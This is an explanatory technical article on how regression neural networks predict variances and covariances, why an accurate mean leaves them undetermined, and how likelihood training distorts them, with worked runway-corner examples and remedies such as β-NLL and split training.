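# Calibration of Predicted Variances and Covariances in Neural Regression

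## What a regression network says about its own errors

A regression network is a neural network that predicts quantities, such as temperature or position, rather than categories. The simplest kind outputs one number per quantity and doesn't indicate how far off that number might be. Some regression networks also output a variance for each number. A network that predicts several quantities at once can output a covariance matrix, a square table that gives the expected size of each error and the extent to which the errors vary together. Calibration is the agreement between this predicted uncertainty and the actual errors. A network can make good predictions and still be poorly calibrated. For example, it can locate an object to within a pixel or two in image after image but give error bars that are half as wide as they should be, or equally wide in fog and in sunshine.

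One example will illustrate most of the definitions. As an aircraft approaches a runway, a camera takes a picture, and a network has to predict the horizontal and vertical pixel coordinates of one corner of the runway. For this task, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, a project led from Airbus, drew an ellipse around each predicted corner to mark the region that should contain the true corner with 95% probability.

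### Residuals, variance and covariance

The target is the value the network should have predicted, here the true position of the corner. The predicted mean is the network's central estimate, and the residual is the target minus the predicted mean. If the network predicts a mean of (310, 204) and the corner is at (312, 205), the residual is (2, 1).

The predicted variance is the network's estimate of the expected squared error in one coordinate. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read because it is in pixels. A predicted variance of 4 means a typical error of about 2 pixels.

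Turning a mean and a variance into probabilities takes an assumption about the shape of the errors. The usual choice is the Gaussian distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, which the mean μ and the variance σ² determine completely. Its density at a value y is

p(y) = exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

If errors are Gaussian, about 68.3% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 95.4% within two. A predicted mean of 310 with a variance of 4 then implies a probability of roughly 95% that the coordinate lies between 306 and 314. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, found that a Gaussian fitted their runway-corner errors well, but Klushyn and colleagues, testing on a general collection of photographs, found large errors more often than a Gaussian predicts.

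Noise is homoscedastic when its size is the same for every input and heteroscedastic when its size depends on the input. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives laser range sensors as an example of heteroscedastic noise, since their error usually grows in proportion to distance.

With two coordinates there is one more thing to predict. Suppose the runway's edge crosses the picture diagonally, so that the network's mistakes tend to slide along the edge. A positive horizontal residual then usually comes with a positive vertical one. The covariance is the expected product of the two residuals, and the correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which puts it between −1 and 1. Say the network outputs this covariance matrix for the corner:

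| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 4 | 1.2 |
| Vertical | 1.2 | 1 |

The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances on the diagonal, 2 pixels and 1 pixel. The covariance is 1.2 in both off-diagonal entries, so the correlation is 1.2 / (2 × 1) = 0.6.

A two-dimensional Gaussian has constant density along ellipses centred on its mean, and the covariance matrix determines their shape. For this matrix, the 95% ellipse reaches 5.1 pixels from the centre along its long axis and 1.9 pixels along its short axis, with the long axis tilted about 19 degrees from the horizontal. If the correlation were zero, the ellipse would not be tilted, and if the variances were also equal, it would be a circle.

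The ellipse's tilt changes which errors are surprising. Residuals of (2, 1) and (2, −1) are equally long in pixels, but (2, 1) points roughly along the ellipse and (2, −1) cuts across it. The Mahalanobis distance measures a residual's length in units of the predicted covariance. Its square is 1.25 for the first residual and 5 for the second. If the correlation were set to zero, the squared distance would be 2 for both.

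### A second output for the variance

Training a network on squared error alone yields only a mean. In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), Nix and Weigend added an output unit to estimate the variance at each input. This unit had its own hidden layer, which received both the raw input and the hidden units used for the mean. Since a variance has to be positive, they passed the unit's output through an exponential. The usual version today, called a mean-variance network, has a shared trunk with two "heads", one for the mean and one for the variance.

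The difficulty is what to train the new output on. Every training image comes with the true corner position, but no image comes with a true variance. Nix and Weigend got around this by choosing the loss so that it supplies a target indirectly. The loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the density that the prediction gave to the observed value:

NLL = (y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ² + ½ ln 2π

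The first term is the squared residual divided by the predicted variance, so a large miss costs much more when the network has predicted a small variance. By itself this term would reward an enormous variance everywhere. The second term charges for that, since it rises as the variance rises. The last term is a constant and has no effect on training. For a residual of 2 pixels, the balance works out as follows:

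| Predicted variance | Error term | Variance term | NLL with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.11 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 1.39 | 2.43 |

The NLL is lowest at a variance of 4, which is the squared residual. A network normally cannot fit a separate variance to every image, because it has to give similar variances to similar images. Across a group of similar images, the NLL is lowest when the variance equals the group's average squared residual, which is the variance the network should predict.

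Nix and Weigend trained their network in three phases, because training everything together from the start often led to poor solutions. They fitted the mean alone on half of the data, then froze it and fitted the variance to the squared residuals on the other half. Finally, they unfroze all the weights and minimised the full NLL on a fresh split. They tested the method on an artificial curve whose noise variance they had set to range from 0.02 to about 1. After training on 1,000 points, 67.0% of the errors on 100,000 new points fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, very close to the Gaussian figures. The test conditions were favourable, since the problem had only one input and the noise had exactly the assumed distribution.

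### Predicting a whole covariance matrix

For d outputs, the residual r becomes a list of d numbers and the variance becomes a d-by-d matrix Σ. The loss keeps its form:

NLL = ½ rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r + ½ ln |Σ| + (d/2) ln 2π

The product rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the first term again penalizes errors that are large relative to the predicted spread, and now also penalizes errors in an unexpected direction. The determinant |Σ| grows with the area of the ellipse (or its volume, in more dimensions), so the second term penalizes predicting a large ellipse. With the matrix above, the residual (2, 1) gives an NLL of 2.93 and (2, −1) gives 4.81. Setting the correlation to zero gives 3.53 for both. If the errors do have a correlation of 0.6, residuals like (2, 1) are more common than residuals like (2, −1), and using the full matrix lowers the NLL by 0.22 on average.

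A covariance matrix must be symmetric and positive definite. Positive definite means that every weighted sum of the outputs has a positive variance. A matrix built directly from a network's raw values may not meet these conditions, but there are a few ways to guarantee them.

The simplest form of covariance matrix is diagonal. The network predicts d variances, each constrained to be positive, and all covariances are set to zero. Valentin and colleagues did this for their runway corners. The ellipse can then stretch but not tilt. Shukla, Salzmann and Alahi (2023), in *TIC-TAC*, object that this loses much of the benefit of having a covariance, including the ability to update one output after observing another. In the running example, if another instrument showed the horizontal residual to be 2 pixels, the full matrix would shift the vertical estimate by 1.2 / 4 × 2 = 0.6 pixels and cut its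 variance from 1 to 0.64, whereas a diagonal matrix would leave both unchanged.

A network can also predict the variances and the correlations separately. Russell and Reale (2019), in *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, used an exponential for the variances and a function that stays between −1 and 1 for the correlations. This guarantees a valid covariance matrix for two outputs, but not for three. For example, the network could predict a correlation of 0.9 between the first output and each of the other two, and −0.9 between those two. With unit variances, the first output minus the other two would then have a variance of −2.4, which is impossible.

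The common solution is for the network to output a lower-triangular matrix L, one with zeros above the diagonal, and to compute the covariance as Σ = L Lᵀ. L is called the Cholesky factor, and as long as its diagonal is positive, the product is a valid covariance matrix. For the runway corner, the rows of L are (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which give back the variances 4 and 1 and the covariance 1.2. The entry 2 is the standard deviation of the horizontal error, and 0.8 is the standard deviation of the vertical error once the horizontal error is known. *RaCo* (2026), a system for finding matching points in pairs of images, outputs just the three non-zero entries of L for each point. *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels* (2026) applies the same factorisation to satellite data and keeps the diagonal positive with softplus, a smooth function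 whose values are all above zero. *Structured Uncertainty Prediction Networks* (2018) instead predicts a factor of the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹, which appears in the NLL, so no matrix has to be inverted.

A full covariance matrix for d outputs has d variances and d(d − 1)/2 distinct covariances, or d(d + 1)/2 numbers. The speech-quality network in *Multivariate Probabilistic Assessment of Speech Quality* (2025) has five outputs, so it produces 15 numbers for the covariance factor and 5 for the means. A hundred outputs would need 5,050 numbers for the factor. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that a full factor becomes computationally demanding and prone to overfitting when there are many outputs.

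Programmers often put a small floor under the diagonal of L to keep the arithmetic stable, but this can make a model overestimate variance. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, show this in a weather model with five outputs, two of which, air pressure at the station and air pressure converted to sea level, are almost the same quantity. The difference between the two is very predictable, but the floor kept the model from predicting a small enough variance for it. One hour ahead, the predicted variance of the difference was 10.5 times the actual mean squared error. When Yi and Seo had the model predict the difference directly, with the same floor in the new units, the ratio fell to between 1.0 and 1.3. They also found that setting the correlations to zero in the finished forecasts raised the NLL by 2.3 to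 4.6 per station, far more than the 0.22 in the runway example, because two of the outputs are so closely related.

### Noise, ignorance and width

*Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* writes a prediction's error as the gap between the true underlying function and the network's estimate of it, plus the noise in the observation. Uncertainty about the noise is aleatoric. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where repeated attempts keep giving slightly different lengths. Uncertainty about the right model is epistemic, and more or better training data can reduce it. For example, a network trained on only a handful of snow-covered runways has high epistemic uncertainty when it makes a prediction for another one.

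The variance output does not separate noise in the data from the network's own error, because it learns from residuals, which contain both. Nix and Weigend applied their method to measurements of a laser's intensity in which the only noise was rounding, at most half a unit, yet the predicted standard deviations ran from 0.5 to nearly 7. Almost all of that was the network's own error. The output still missed some of the error on new data, where 88.0% of the points fell within two predicted standard deviations instead of 95.4%. Papers often label the variance output "aleatoric" anyway, and the label deserves some suspicion. Estimating the epistemic part requires an additional method, such as comparing several separately trained networks.

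Calibration is also distinct from sharpness, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are. Suppose half of the approach images are clear, with a horizontal error variance of 1, and half are hazy, with a variance of 9. A network that outputs a variance of 5 for every image matches the average squared error, but it is underconfident on the clear images, where its variance is too large, and overconfident on the hazy ones, where its variance is too small. Formal definitions of calibration differ in whether they require agreement overall, within groups or for every input. A network that outputs 1 for the clear images and 9 for the hazy ones is calibrated within each group and is also sharper, with an average standard deviation of 2 pixels instead of 2.24. Sharpness is useful only when the network is also calibrated, since any network can be made sharp by outputting tiny variances.

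### Who uses the predicted covariance

Much of the demand for predicted uncertainties comes from systems that combine many uncertain measurements. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking a moving object, weighs each new measurement according to the covariance supplied with it. Russell and Reale gave one a network's estimates of an object's position in simulated video. With a single fixed covariance for all frames, the average error in the object's estimated velocity was 2.00 mm/s. Predicting a separate variance for each coordinate in each frame reduced the error to 1.87 mm/s, and predicting the full covariance reduced it to 1.36 mm/s. The position estimates were identical in all three cases, so the entire improvement came from the predicted uncertainties.

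*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) attaches variances to predicted properties of molecules and to models of the forces between atoms. Valdenegro-Toro notes that blood tests already come with a confidence interval, and that physicians expect something similar from a model before they trust it.

For aircraft landing, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) uses the predicted covariance of each image point to weight the estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation, and to calculate that estimate's uncertainty. Valentin and colleagues also use the variances to detect faults, by checking whether the predicted corners fit the runway's known shape, allowing for their predicted uncertainty. If the variances are too small, ordinary errors trigger so many alarms that the system may become unusable. If they are too large, the check misses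 more bad predictions.

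## Why an accurate mean leaves the covariance undetermined

The most common score for a regression network is its mean squared error, the average of (y − μ)² over a set of test examples, summed over outputs if there are several. The predicted covariance Σ doesn't appear in this formula. With the means held fixed, multiplying every covariance matrix by a hundred would not change the mean squared error, and neither would flipping the sign of every correlation in a two-output network. The same is true of any other score that uses only the predicted mean and the target, such as the average distance between them in pixels.

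A low mean squared error is therefore compatible with any covariance. Jordahn and colleagues, for example, report models with the same mean errors but different NLLs. The training data can in principle determine the covariance, but they contain much less direct information about it than about the mean.

### One target per input

The training images have labels for the mean but none for the variance, so the covariance has to be inferred, as Shukla and colleagues point out. Labeling the variance would require measuring the spread of many targets for the same image. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) notes that experimental scientists often repeat their measurements, but that the vast majority of datasets have a single target per input.

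A single target gives little information about the variance, even if the predicted mean is perfect. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a variance of 4. The squared residual is then 4 on average, but half of the time it is below 1.8, and one time in ten it is above 10.8. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) trains a variance network on the squared residuals of a fixed mean. It treats each squared residual as a draw from a Gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, and the network estimates the average of that distribution, which is the noise variance.

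A single residual is even less useful for estimating a correlation. The residual (2, 1) has squares of 4 and 1 and a product of 2, so it gives a correlation of 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. Any residual with no zero component gives either 1 or −1. A correlation of 0.6 can only come from averaging over many residuals.

Two independent targets for the same input would make it possible to estimate the noise variance without knowing the mean. Both targets contain the same true value, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the expected value of half the squared difference is the noise variance. Foglia and colleagues prove that a calibrated model trained on such pairs can separate the noise from its own error, and that with one target per input it can learn only the total of the two.

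When each input has one target, the only available comparisons are between different inputs. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Nearly-minimax variance estimation under rough random design*, discuss what happens then. If the noise variance is V and the true function is f, the expected value of half the squared difference between two targets is

V + ½ (f(x) − f(x′))²

If the true corner positions in two images are 310 and 316 pixels and the noise variance is 4, the sample variance of the two observed positions has an expected value of 4 + 18 = 22, where the 18 comes from the difference between the true positions. Pairs of more similar images would give a better estimate of the noise variance, but such pairs are rare when the input has many dimensions.

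Aronow and Lopatto calculated how quickly the best possible method can learn the variance in the worst case, even if the variance is the same for all inputs. If the slope of the true function can change only at a limited rate, halving the typical error of the variance estimate takes four times as much data with up to eight input dimensions, and their result implies about 165,000 times as much with 100 dimensions. A network can do much better on real images because they have far more structure than the worst case, but it relies on that structure to do so.

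The same difficulty arises in linear models. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) considers targets that are either pure noise or a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise that accounts for only 1% of the variance. No method can reliably distinguish the two cases with fewer than a constant times √d examples.

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, call the problem "signal-to-noise ambiguity". A flexible network can fit every training target exactly with its mean and predict no noise, or it can predict a constant mean and treat all the variation as noise. In their experiments, the outcome depended on how strongly they penalized complexity in the mean and in the variance.

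The problem is mildest when the noise is homoscedastic. In that case, as *Variational Variance* (2020) explains, one can fit the mean by least squares and then set the variance to the average squared residual. All the residuals are used to estimate one number, so 10,000 of them would determine it to within about 1.4% if the mean were right. When the noise is heteroscedastic, the residuals can't all be pooled, because the variance for hazy images has to be estimated from the residuals on hazy images.

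One remedy is to construct the missing covariance labels. In *Towards Self-Supervised Covariance Estimation in Deep Heteroscedastic Regression*, Shukla, Shameem and colleagues (2025) label each input with the covariance of the targets at neighbouring inputs, giving closer neighbours more weight. They found these labels surprisingly effective. But Aronow and Lopatto's formula also applies here, and any change in the true function between neighbours is included in the label as noise.

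### What a squared residual contains

Residuals have a similar impurity. Write the target as y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true mean at input x and ε is noise with an average of zero and a variance of s²(x). The residual is then the noise plus the error of the predicted mean:

r = y − μ(x) = ε + (f(x) − μ(x))

Squaring it gives

r² = ε² + 2ε(f(x) − μ(x)) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

Now average over the noise while keeping the input and the predicted mean fixed. The average of ε² is the noise variance. The middle term disappears, because ε is zero on average and the error of the mean is a constant. What remains is

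E[r²] = s²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The expected squared residual is the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. This holds for new data because the noise in the target had no influence on the predicted mean. On the training data, a network can partly fit the noise, which makes its residuals too small.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) show in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* that a variance head trained with the Gaussian NLL will overestimate the noise even if it fits its data perfectly. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared residual, which exceeds the noise variance by the average squared error of the predicted mean. This holds whether the noise is constant or depends on the input.

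The size of the overestimate depends on how the error of the mean compares with the noise:

| Error of the mean (pixels) | Expected squared residual, noise variance 4 | Expected squared residual, noise variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

An error of 1 pixel adds a quarter to the variance in noisy images and multiplies it by five in clean ones.

With several outputs, errors in the predicted means also create correlations between the residuals. If b is the vector of these errors and S is the noise covariance, the residual vector r has an expected r rᵀ of S + b bᵀ. Suppose the noise in the two corner coordinates is uncorrelated with a variance of 1 each, but in a certain kind of image the predicted corner is always 1 pixel too low in both coordinates. The expected square of each residual is then 2, and the expected product of the two residuals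 is 1. A covariance head trained on these residuals would learn a correlation of 0.5, although the noise is uncorrelated.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the variance is for. Someone who wants to know how far off a prediction is likely to be needs the total, including the error of the mean, but someone measuring a sensor's noise doesn't. Even the correct total can give a misleading distribution. *Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions* (Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck) gives an example in which the true distribution has a variance of 1 and the predicted mean is off by 3. A predicted variance of 10 matches the expected squared error exactly, since 1 + 3² = 10. But the predicted Gaussian puts half the outcomes on each side of its mean, when 99.9% of them will fall on the same side.

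Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show the contamination in a simulation. They generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where there is a lot. They trained a group of networks to predict both the mean and the variance. On the left, the networks smoothed over the oscillations and predicted considerable noise. Increasing the training set from 100 points to 500 reduced the average gap between the predicted and true noise standard deviations from 0.235 to 0.122, but the networks still overestimated the noise on the left.

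### What an accurate mean contributes

An accurate mean does help. It makes the residuals smaller, so the correct variance is smaller and the predictions can be sharper. It also reduces the contamination, which is the square of the mean's error, so reducing that error from 3 pixels to 1 removes eight ninths of the contamination.

The kind of error in the fitted mean matters as well as its size. Wang, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of mean on variance function estimation in nonparametric regression*, distinguish bias, which is systematic error, from the random scatter that comes from fitting the mean to limited data. Smoothing the squared residuals over neighbouring inputs can average out the scatter but can't remove the bias. So when the true mean is rough, the best fitted mean for estimating the variance is the one with the least bias, even if another has a lower mean squared error.

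They tested this on data with a smoothly varying noise variance between 0.5 and 0.75 and a mean that was either constant or a sine wave. One method smoothed the squared residuals of a fitted mean. The other used squared differences between neighbouring targets, which amounts to using each point's neighbour as a crude, scattered, but nearly unbiased mean. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated variance:

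| True mean | Residuals of a fitted mean | Differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0030 | 0.0038 |
| 5 waves | 0.0716 | 0.0034 |
| 10 waves | 0.0844 | 0.0038 |
| 20 waves | 0.0836 | 0.0035 |

The residual method was slightly better for the constant mean and more than twenty times worse for the waves. The size of its error on the waves suggests that it counted nearly the whole wave as noise, since the waves have an average square of 0.28, and 0.28 squared is about 0.08. The method based on differences did well because this problem had one input dimension and closely spaced points, which an image dataset lacks.

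*Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) also learns its variances from residuals. It aims for a stable and reasonable estimate of the noise, without guaranteeing the true variance at each point.

A network that predicts the mean perfectly must still learn how the noise depends on the input. Jordahn and colleagues illustrate this with the formula y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε, in which the mean depends only on the input x₁ and the size of the noise only on x₂. If ε has a variance of 1 and b is 1, the noise variance is 1 at x₂ = 1 and 16 at x₂ = 2. A network can learn the mean perfectly without using x₂, and Jordahn and colleagues suspect that networks trained only to predict the mean discard such information. A variance head attached to the remaining features could then at best predict the average variance, which would be 8.5 if the two values of x₂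 were equally common. That is 8.5 times the true variance at x₂ = 1 and about half the true variance at x₂ = 2.

### Correct variances with the wrong correlation

A network can also predict every mean and variance correctly but get the covariance wrong. Suppose it predicts the horizontal positions of the runway's left and right corners. The two errors each have a true variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because whatever shifts one corner in the image usually shifts the other. The network predicts both variances correctly but sets the correlation to zero.

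No check on either corner alone will reveal a problem. The trouble starts when a calculation uses both. The difference between the two positions is the runway's apparent width, and their sum is twice the position of its centre. For two errors r₁ and r₂,

Var(r₁ + r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) + 2 Cov(r₁, r₂)

Var(r₁ − r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) − 2 Cov(r₁, r₂)

With a correlation of zero, the predicted variance is 2 in both cases. The true values are quite different:

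| Quantity | Predicted variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|
| Left corner | 1 | 1 |
| Right corner | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 3.8 |
| Difference | 2 | 0.2 |

The same covariance matrix is overconfident about the sum and underconfident about the difference. If the errors are Gaussian, a nominal 95% interval for the sum contains it about 84.5% of the time. For the difference, the predicted variance is ten times too large, so a system that used the runway's width to detect faults would miss errors it should flag. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant can't fix this, because the sum needs a larger variance and the difference a smaller one.

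### Combining the network with a sensor

A wrong variance does the most damage when another system acts on it. Suppose an aircraft has two estimates of the same position, one from a sensor and one from a network, and their errors are independent. The sensor's errors have a variance of 1, matching its stated variance. The network's errors have a variance of 4, but its predicted variance is 0.25.

The standard way to combine them is inverse-variance weighting, in which each estimate gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance. Here the proportions are 1 for the sensor and 1 / 0.25 = 4 for the network, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The variance of the combined error is the sum of the true variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

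0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 4 = 0.04 + 2.56 = 2.6

The sensor alone would have had a variance of 1, so adding the network has made the estimate much worse. The system's calculated variance does not reflect this, because it is based on the variances the system was given, as 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If the errors are Gaussian, the system's 95% interval contains the true position only 41% of the time.

With the correct variance of 4, the weights would be 0.8 for the sensor and 0.2 for the network, and the result would have a variance of 0.8, better than either estimate alone. The following table adds two more cases, with the network's means the same throughout:

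| Network's predicted variance | Network's weight | Calculated variance of the result | True variance of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

At a predicted variance of 1.5, combining the network's estimate with the sensor's gives the aircraft no benefit over using the sensor alone, and below 1.5 it makes the result worse. Predictions of 0.25 and 64 are both wrong by a factor of 16, but the overconfident prediction, 0.25, is far more harmful. Underconfidence loses most of the network's potential benefit, but in this example it never makes the result worse than the sensor alone.

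### Calibrated and useless

A calibrated variance doesn't guarantee a good mean either. Suppose the true horizontal positions of the corner follow a Gaussian distribution across all the approach images, with a mean of 310 pixels and a variance of 2,500, and that the noise adds a variance of 4. A network that ignores the image and always outputs a mean of 310 and a variance of 2,504 is useless for landing an aircraft, but it is calibrated on average. Its expected squared error is exactly 2,504, and its 95% intervals contain 95% of the corners.

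Foglia and colleagues give the general rule that a calibrated model's variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the true means, both taken over the inputs that the model doesn't distinguish. A model that always makes the same prediction doesn't distinguish any inputs, so the variance of the true means is at its largest. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) gives a matching limit for accuracy, which is that the mean squared error can't fall below the variance of the targets given the features the model receives. With no features, that limit is the variance of the targets over the whole population.

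Many networks between the constant one and an ideal one are equally well calibrated. A network that could distinguish only whether the true position was left or right of 310 would have a calibrated variance of about 912. The ideal network, which locates every corner as precisely as the noise allows, would have a variance of 4. The mean squared errors of the three networks (2,504, 912 and 4) distinguish them, but their calibration doesn't.

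## How training on likelihood can distort the variance

A mean-variance network learns both outputs from one loss, and the predicted variance affects how it learns the mean. Under the Gaussian NLL, an example with a large predicted variance has little influence on the mean. If the predicted mean is wrong for some kind of image, the predicted variance for those images grows to match the errors, and the network then learns the mean more slowly from them. It may end up predicting a large variance where it should have learned a better mean.

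### The two gradients

Training adjusts a network in small steps that lower the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to an output is the rate at which the loss rises as the output rises, so each step moves the output in the direction opposite to its gradient. Writing v for the predicted variance and leaving out the constant, the NLL of one example is

NLL = (y − μ)² / 2v + ½ ln v

Its gradient with respect to the mean, for a fixed variance, is

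(μ − y) / v

If the network predicts 310 and the target is 312, this is negative, so training raises the mean towards the target. (Jordahn and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, which would drive the mean away from the target.) The gradient with respect to the variance, for a fixed mean, is

(v − (y − μ)²) / 2v²

This derivative is positive when the variance exceeds the squared residual and negative when the variance is smaller, so training moves the variance towards the squared residual.

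Half the squared error has a gradient of μ − y, so the NLL changes the mean's gradient only by dividing it by v. The effect can be large. For a target 2 pixels above the predicted mean, the gradients are:

| Predicted variance | Gradient for the mean | Gradient for the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −8 | −30 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.02 | 0.0048 |

For the same error, the gradient with respect to the mean is 400 times smaller at a predicted variance of 100 than at 0.25. A variance that is too large also shrinks slowly, because the gradient with respect to the variance is only 0.0048 at 100. A network that outputs the logarithm of the variance, like Nix and Weigend's, avoids this slow shrinking because the gradient with respect to the logarithm is 0.48, but its mean still learns slowly.

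Shukla and colleagues note that too small a variance can make the steps so large that they disrupt training, and too large a variance can bring training to a stop. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), which deals with datasets where some target values are rare, calls the slow training caused by large variance "optimization laziness".

### Noisy examples and hard examples

Dividing by the variance makes sense when the variance reflects noise, because it gives training examples the same inverse-variance weights that work best for combining a network's estimate with a sensor's. If a clear image and a hazy one show the runway corner at the same position, with noise variances of 1 and 9, these weights give an error variance of 0.9, compared with 2.5 for a plain average.

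But an image can also have a large residual because the network hasn't yet learned to handle that kind of image. Take two images with almost no noise, an easy one with a residual of 0.2 pixels and a hard one with a residual of 10. Under squared error, the hard image would pull on the predicted mean 50 times as strongly as the easy one. The NLL divides each residual by the predicted variance. Once the variances have adjusted to the squared residuals, 0.04 and 100, the pulls are 0.2 / 0.04 = 5 and 10 / 100 = 0.1, so the easy image pulls 50 times as strongly.

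The imbalance also reinforces itself. When the predicted variance equals the squared residual, the loss gradient with respect to the predicted mean has magnitude one divided by the absolute residual, so it grows as an easy image's error shrinks.

### A sine wave that the NLL could not fit

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem on a simple task in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They took 1,000 evenly spaced points between x = 0 and x = 12 on the curve y = 0.4 sin(2πx), which makes twelve full waves, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their network had two hidden layers of 128 units.

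The network needed no more than 100,000 updates to fit the curve as well as the noise allowed when trained on squared error, but it still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates when trained on the NLL. Seitzer and colleagues repeated the NLL training with other random starting points and optimisers, and the root mean squared error never fell below 0.1. The best possible value is 0.01, and predicting zero everywhere would give 0.28.

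The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the size of the waves. This state was fairly stable because the errors above and below the line balanced out. The network then started to fit the waves from the left, and the variance there shrank. The right variance is 0.0001 (the noise variance) for a well-fitted point and about 0.08 for a point on an unfitted wave, so each fitted point has about 800 times the weight of an unfitted one.

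Seitzer and colleagues describe the weighting as a change in how often each point is sampled. Under uniform sampling, each point has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn, but in the badly fitted region the effective chance fell to about 1 in 100,000. They mostly used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients. Adam can compensate for gradients that are small on every example, but not for an imbalance between examples.

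A calibration check might not reveal this failure. If the predicted standard deviation on the unfitted waves is 0.28, it matches the size of the errors there, but it is 28 times the standard deviation of the noise. A better prediction of the mean would have removed almost all of that error.

### Reweighting the loss

As an early remedy, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2017) trained RDeepSense, a system for phones and sensors, on a weighted sum of the NLL and the squared error. With a 10% share of squared error, the hard image above would have a pull of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 × 10 = 2.09 instead of 0.1. The share needs tuning because too much squared error tends to make the variance too small, and too little tends to leave it too large.

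Seitzer and colleagues proposed β-NLL, which multiplies each example's NLL by v^β, where β is a number from 0 to 1. Training treats the multiplier as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. The mean's gradient becomes

(μ − y) / v^(1−β)

With β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL gradient. With β = 1 the variance disappears from the formula, and the gradient is the same as for squared error. The easy and hard images show what happens in between:

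| β | Pull of the easy image | Pull of the hard image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 |

*Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to choose β = 1. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the predicted distribution. Moving the mean by 1 pixel barely changes a distribution with a standard deviation of 10 pixels but greatly changes one with a standard deviation of 0.2 pixels, so the mean can move further in one step when the distribution is wide. For a single Gaussian, following the natural gradient is equivalent, up to constants, to training with β-NLL at β = 1.

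In the experiments of Seitzer and colleagues, β = 0.5 fitted the sine wave without difficulty. They also trained networks to predict how an object would move, in a simple simulation of sliding and in a harder one with a robot arm. The table gives root mean squared errors on test data, and the NLL for the robot arm (which is negative because a probability density can exceed 1):

| Training loss | Error, sliding | Error, robot arm | NLL, robot arm |
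|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.0192 | 0.00163 | −18.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 0.00096 | −24.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0074 | 0.00102 | −21.3 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | 0.00103 | – |

In the sliding task, the NLL-trained network fitted the easy examples very accurately and assigned large variances to a minority of hard ones. The hard examples were the most important because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

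Shukla and colleagues object that β-NLL is not the likelihood of any distribution, so its solution doesn't estimate the true variance. The premise is correct, and it means that the value of the loss can't be used to compare models. Seitzer and colleagues themselves advise monitoring training with the ordinary NLL. The conclusion goes too far, however. The variance's gradient under β-NLL is

(v − (y − μ)²) / 2v^(2−β)

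and its average is zero when v equals the expected squared residual, whatever the value of β. A network that could set the variance separately for every input would reach the same answer as with the NLL. A less flexible network has to compromise between inputs, and a larger β shifts the compromise in favour of the inputs with large variances.

### Separating the mean from the variance

Another approach is to train the mean before the variance can interfere. In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019), Skafte, Jørgensen and Hauberg proposed split training, which uses separate networks for the mean and the variance. They trained only the mean network for the first half of training, using squared error. They then alternated between the two networks, training one to minimise the NLL while keeping the other fixed. The residuals should be reasonably small by the time the variance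 network starts training.

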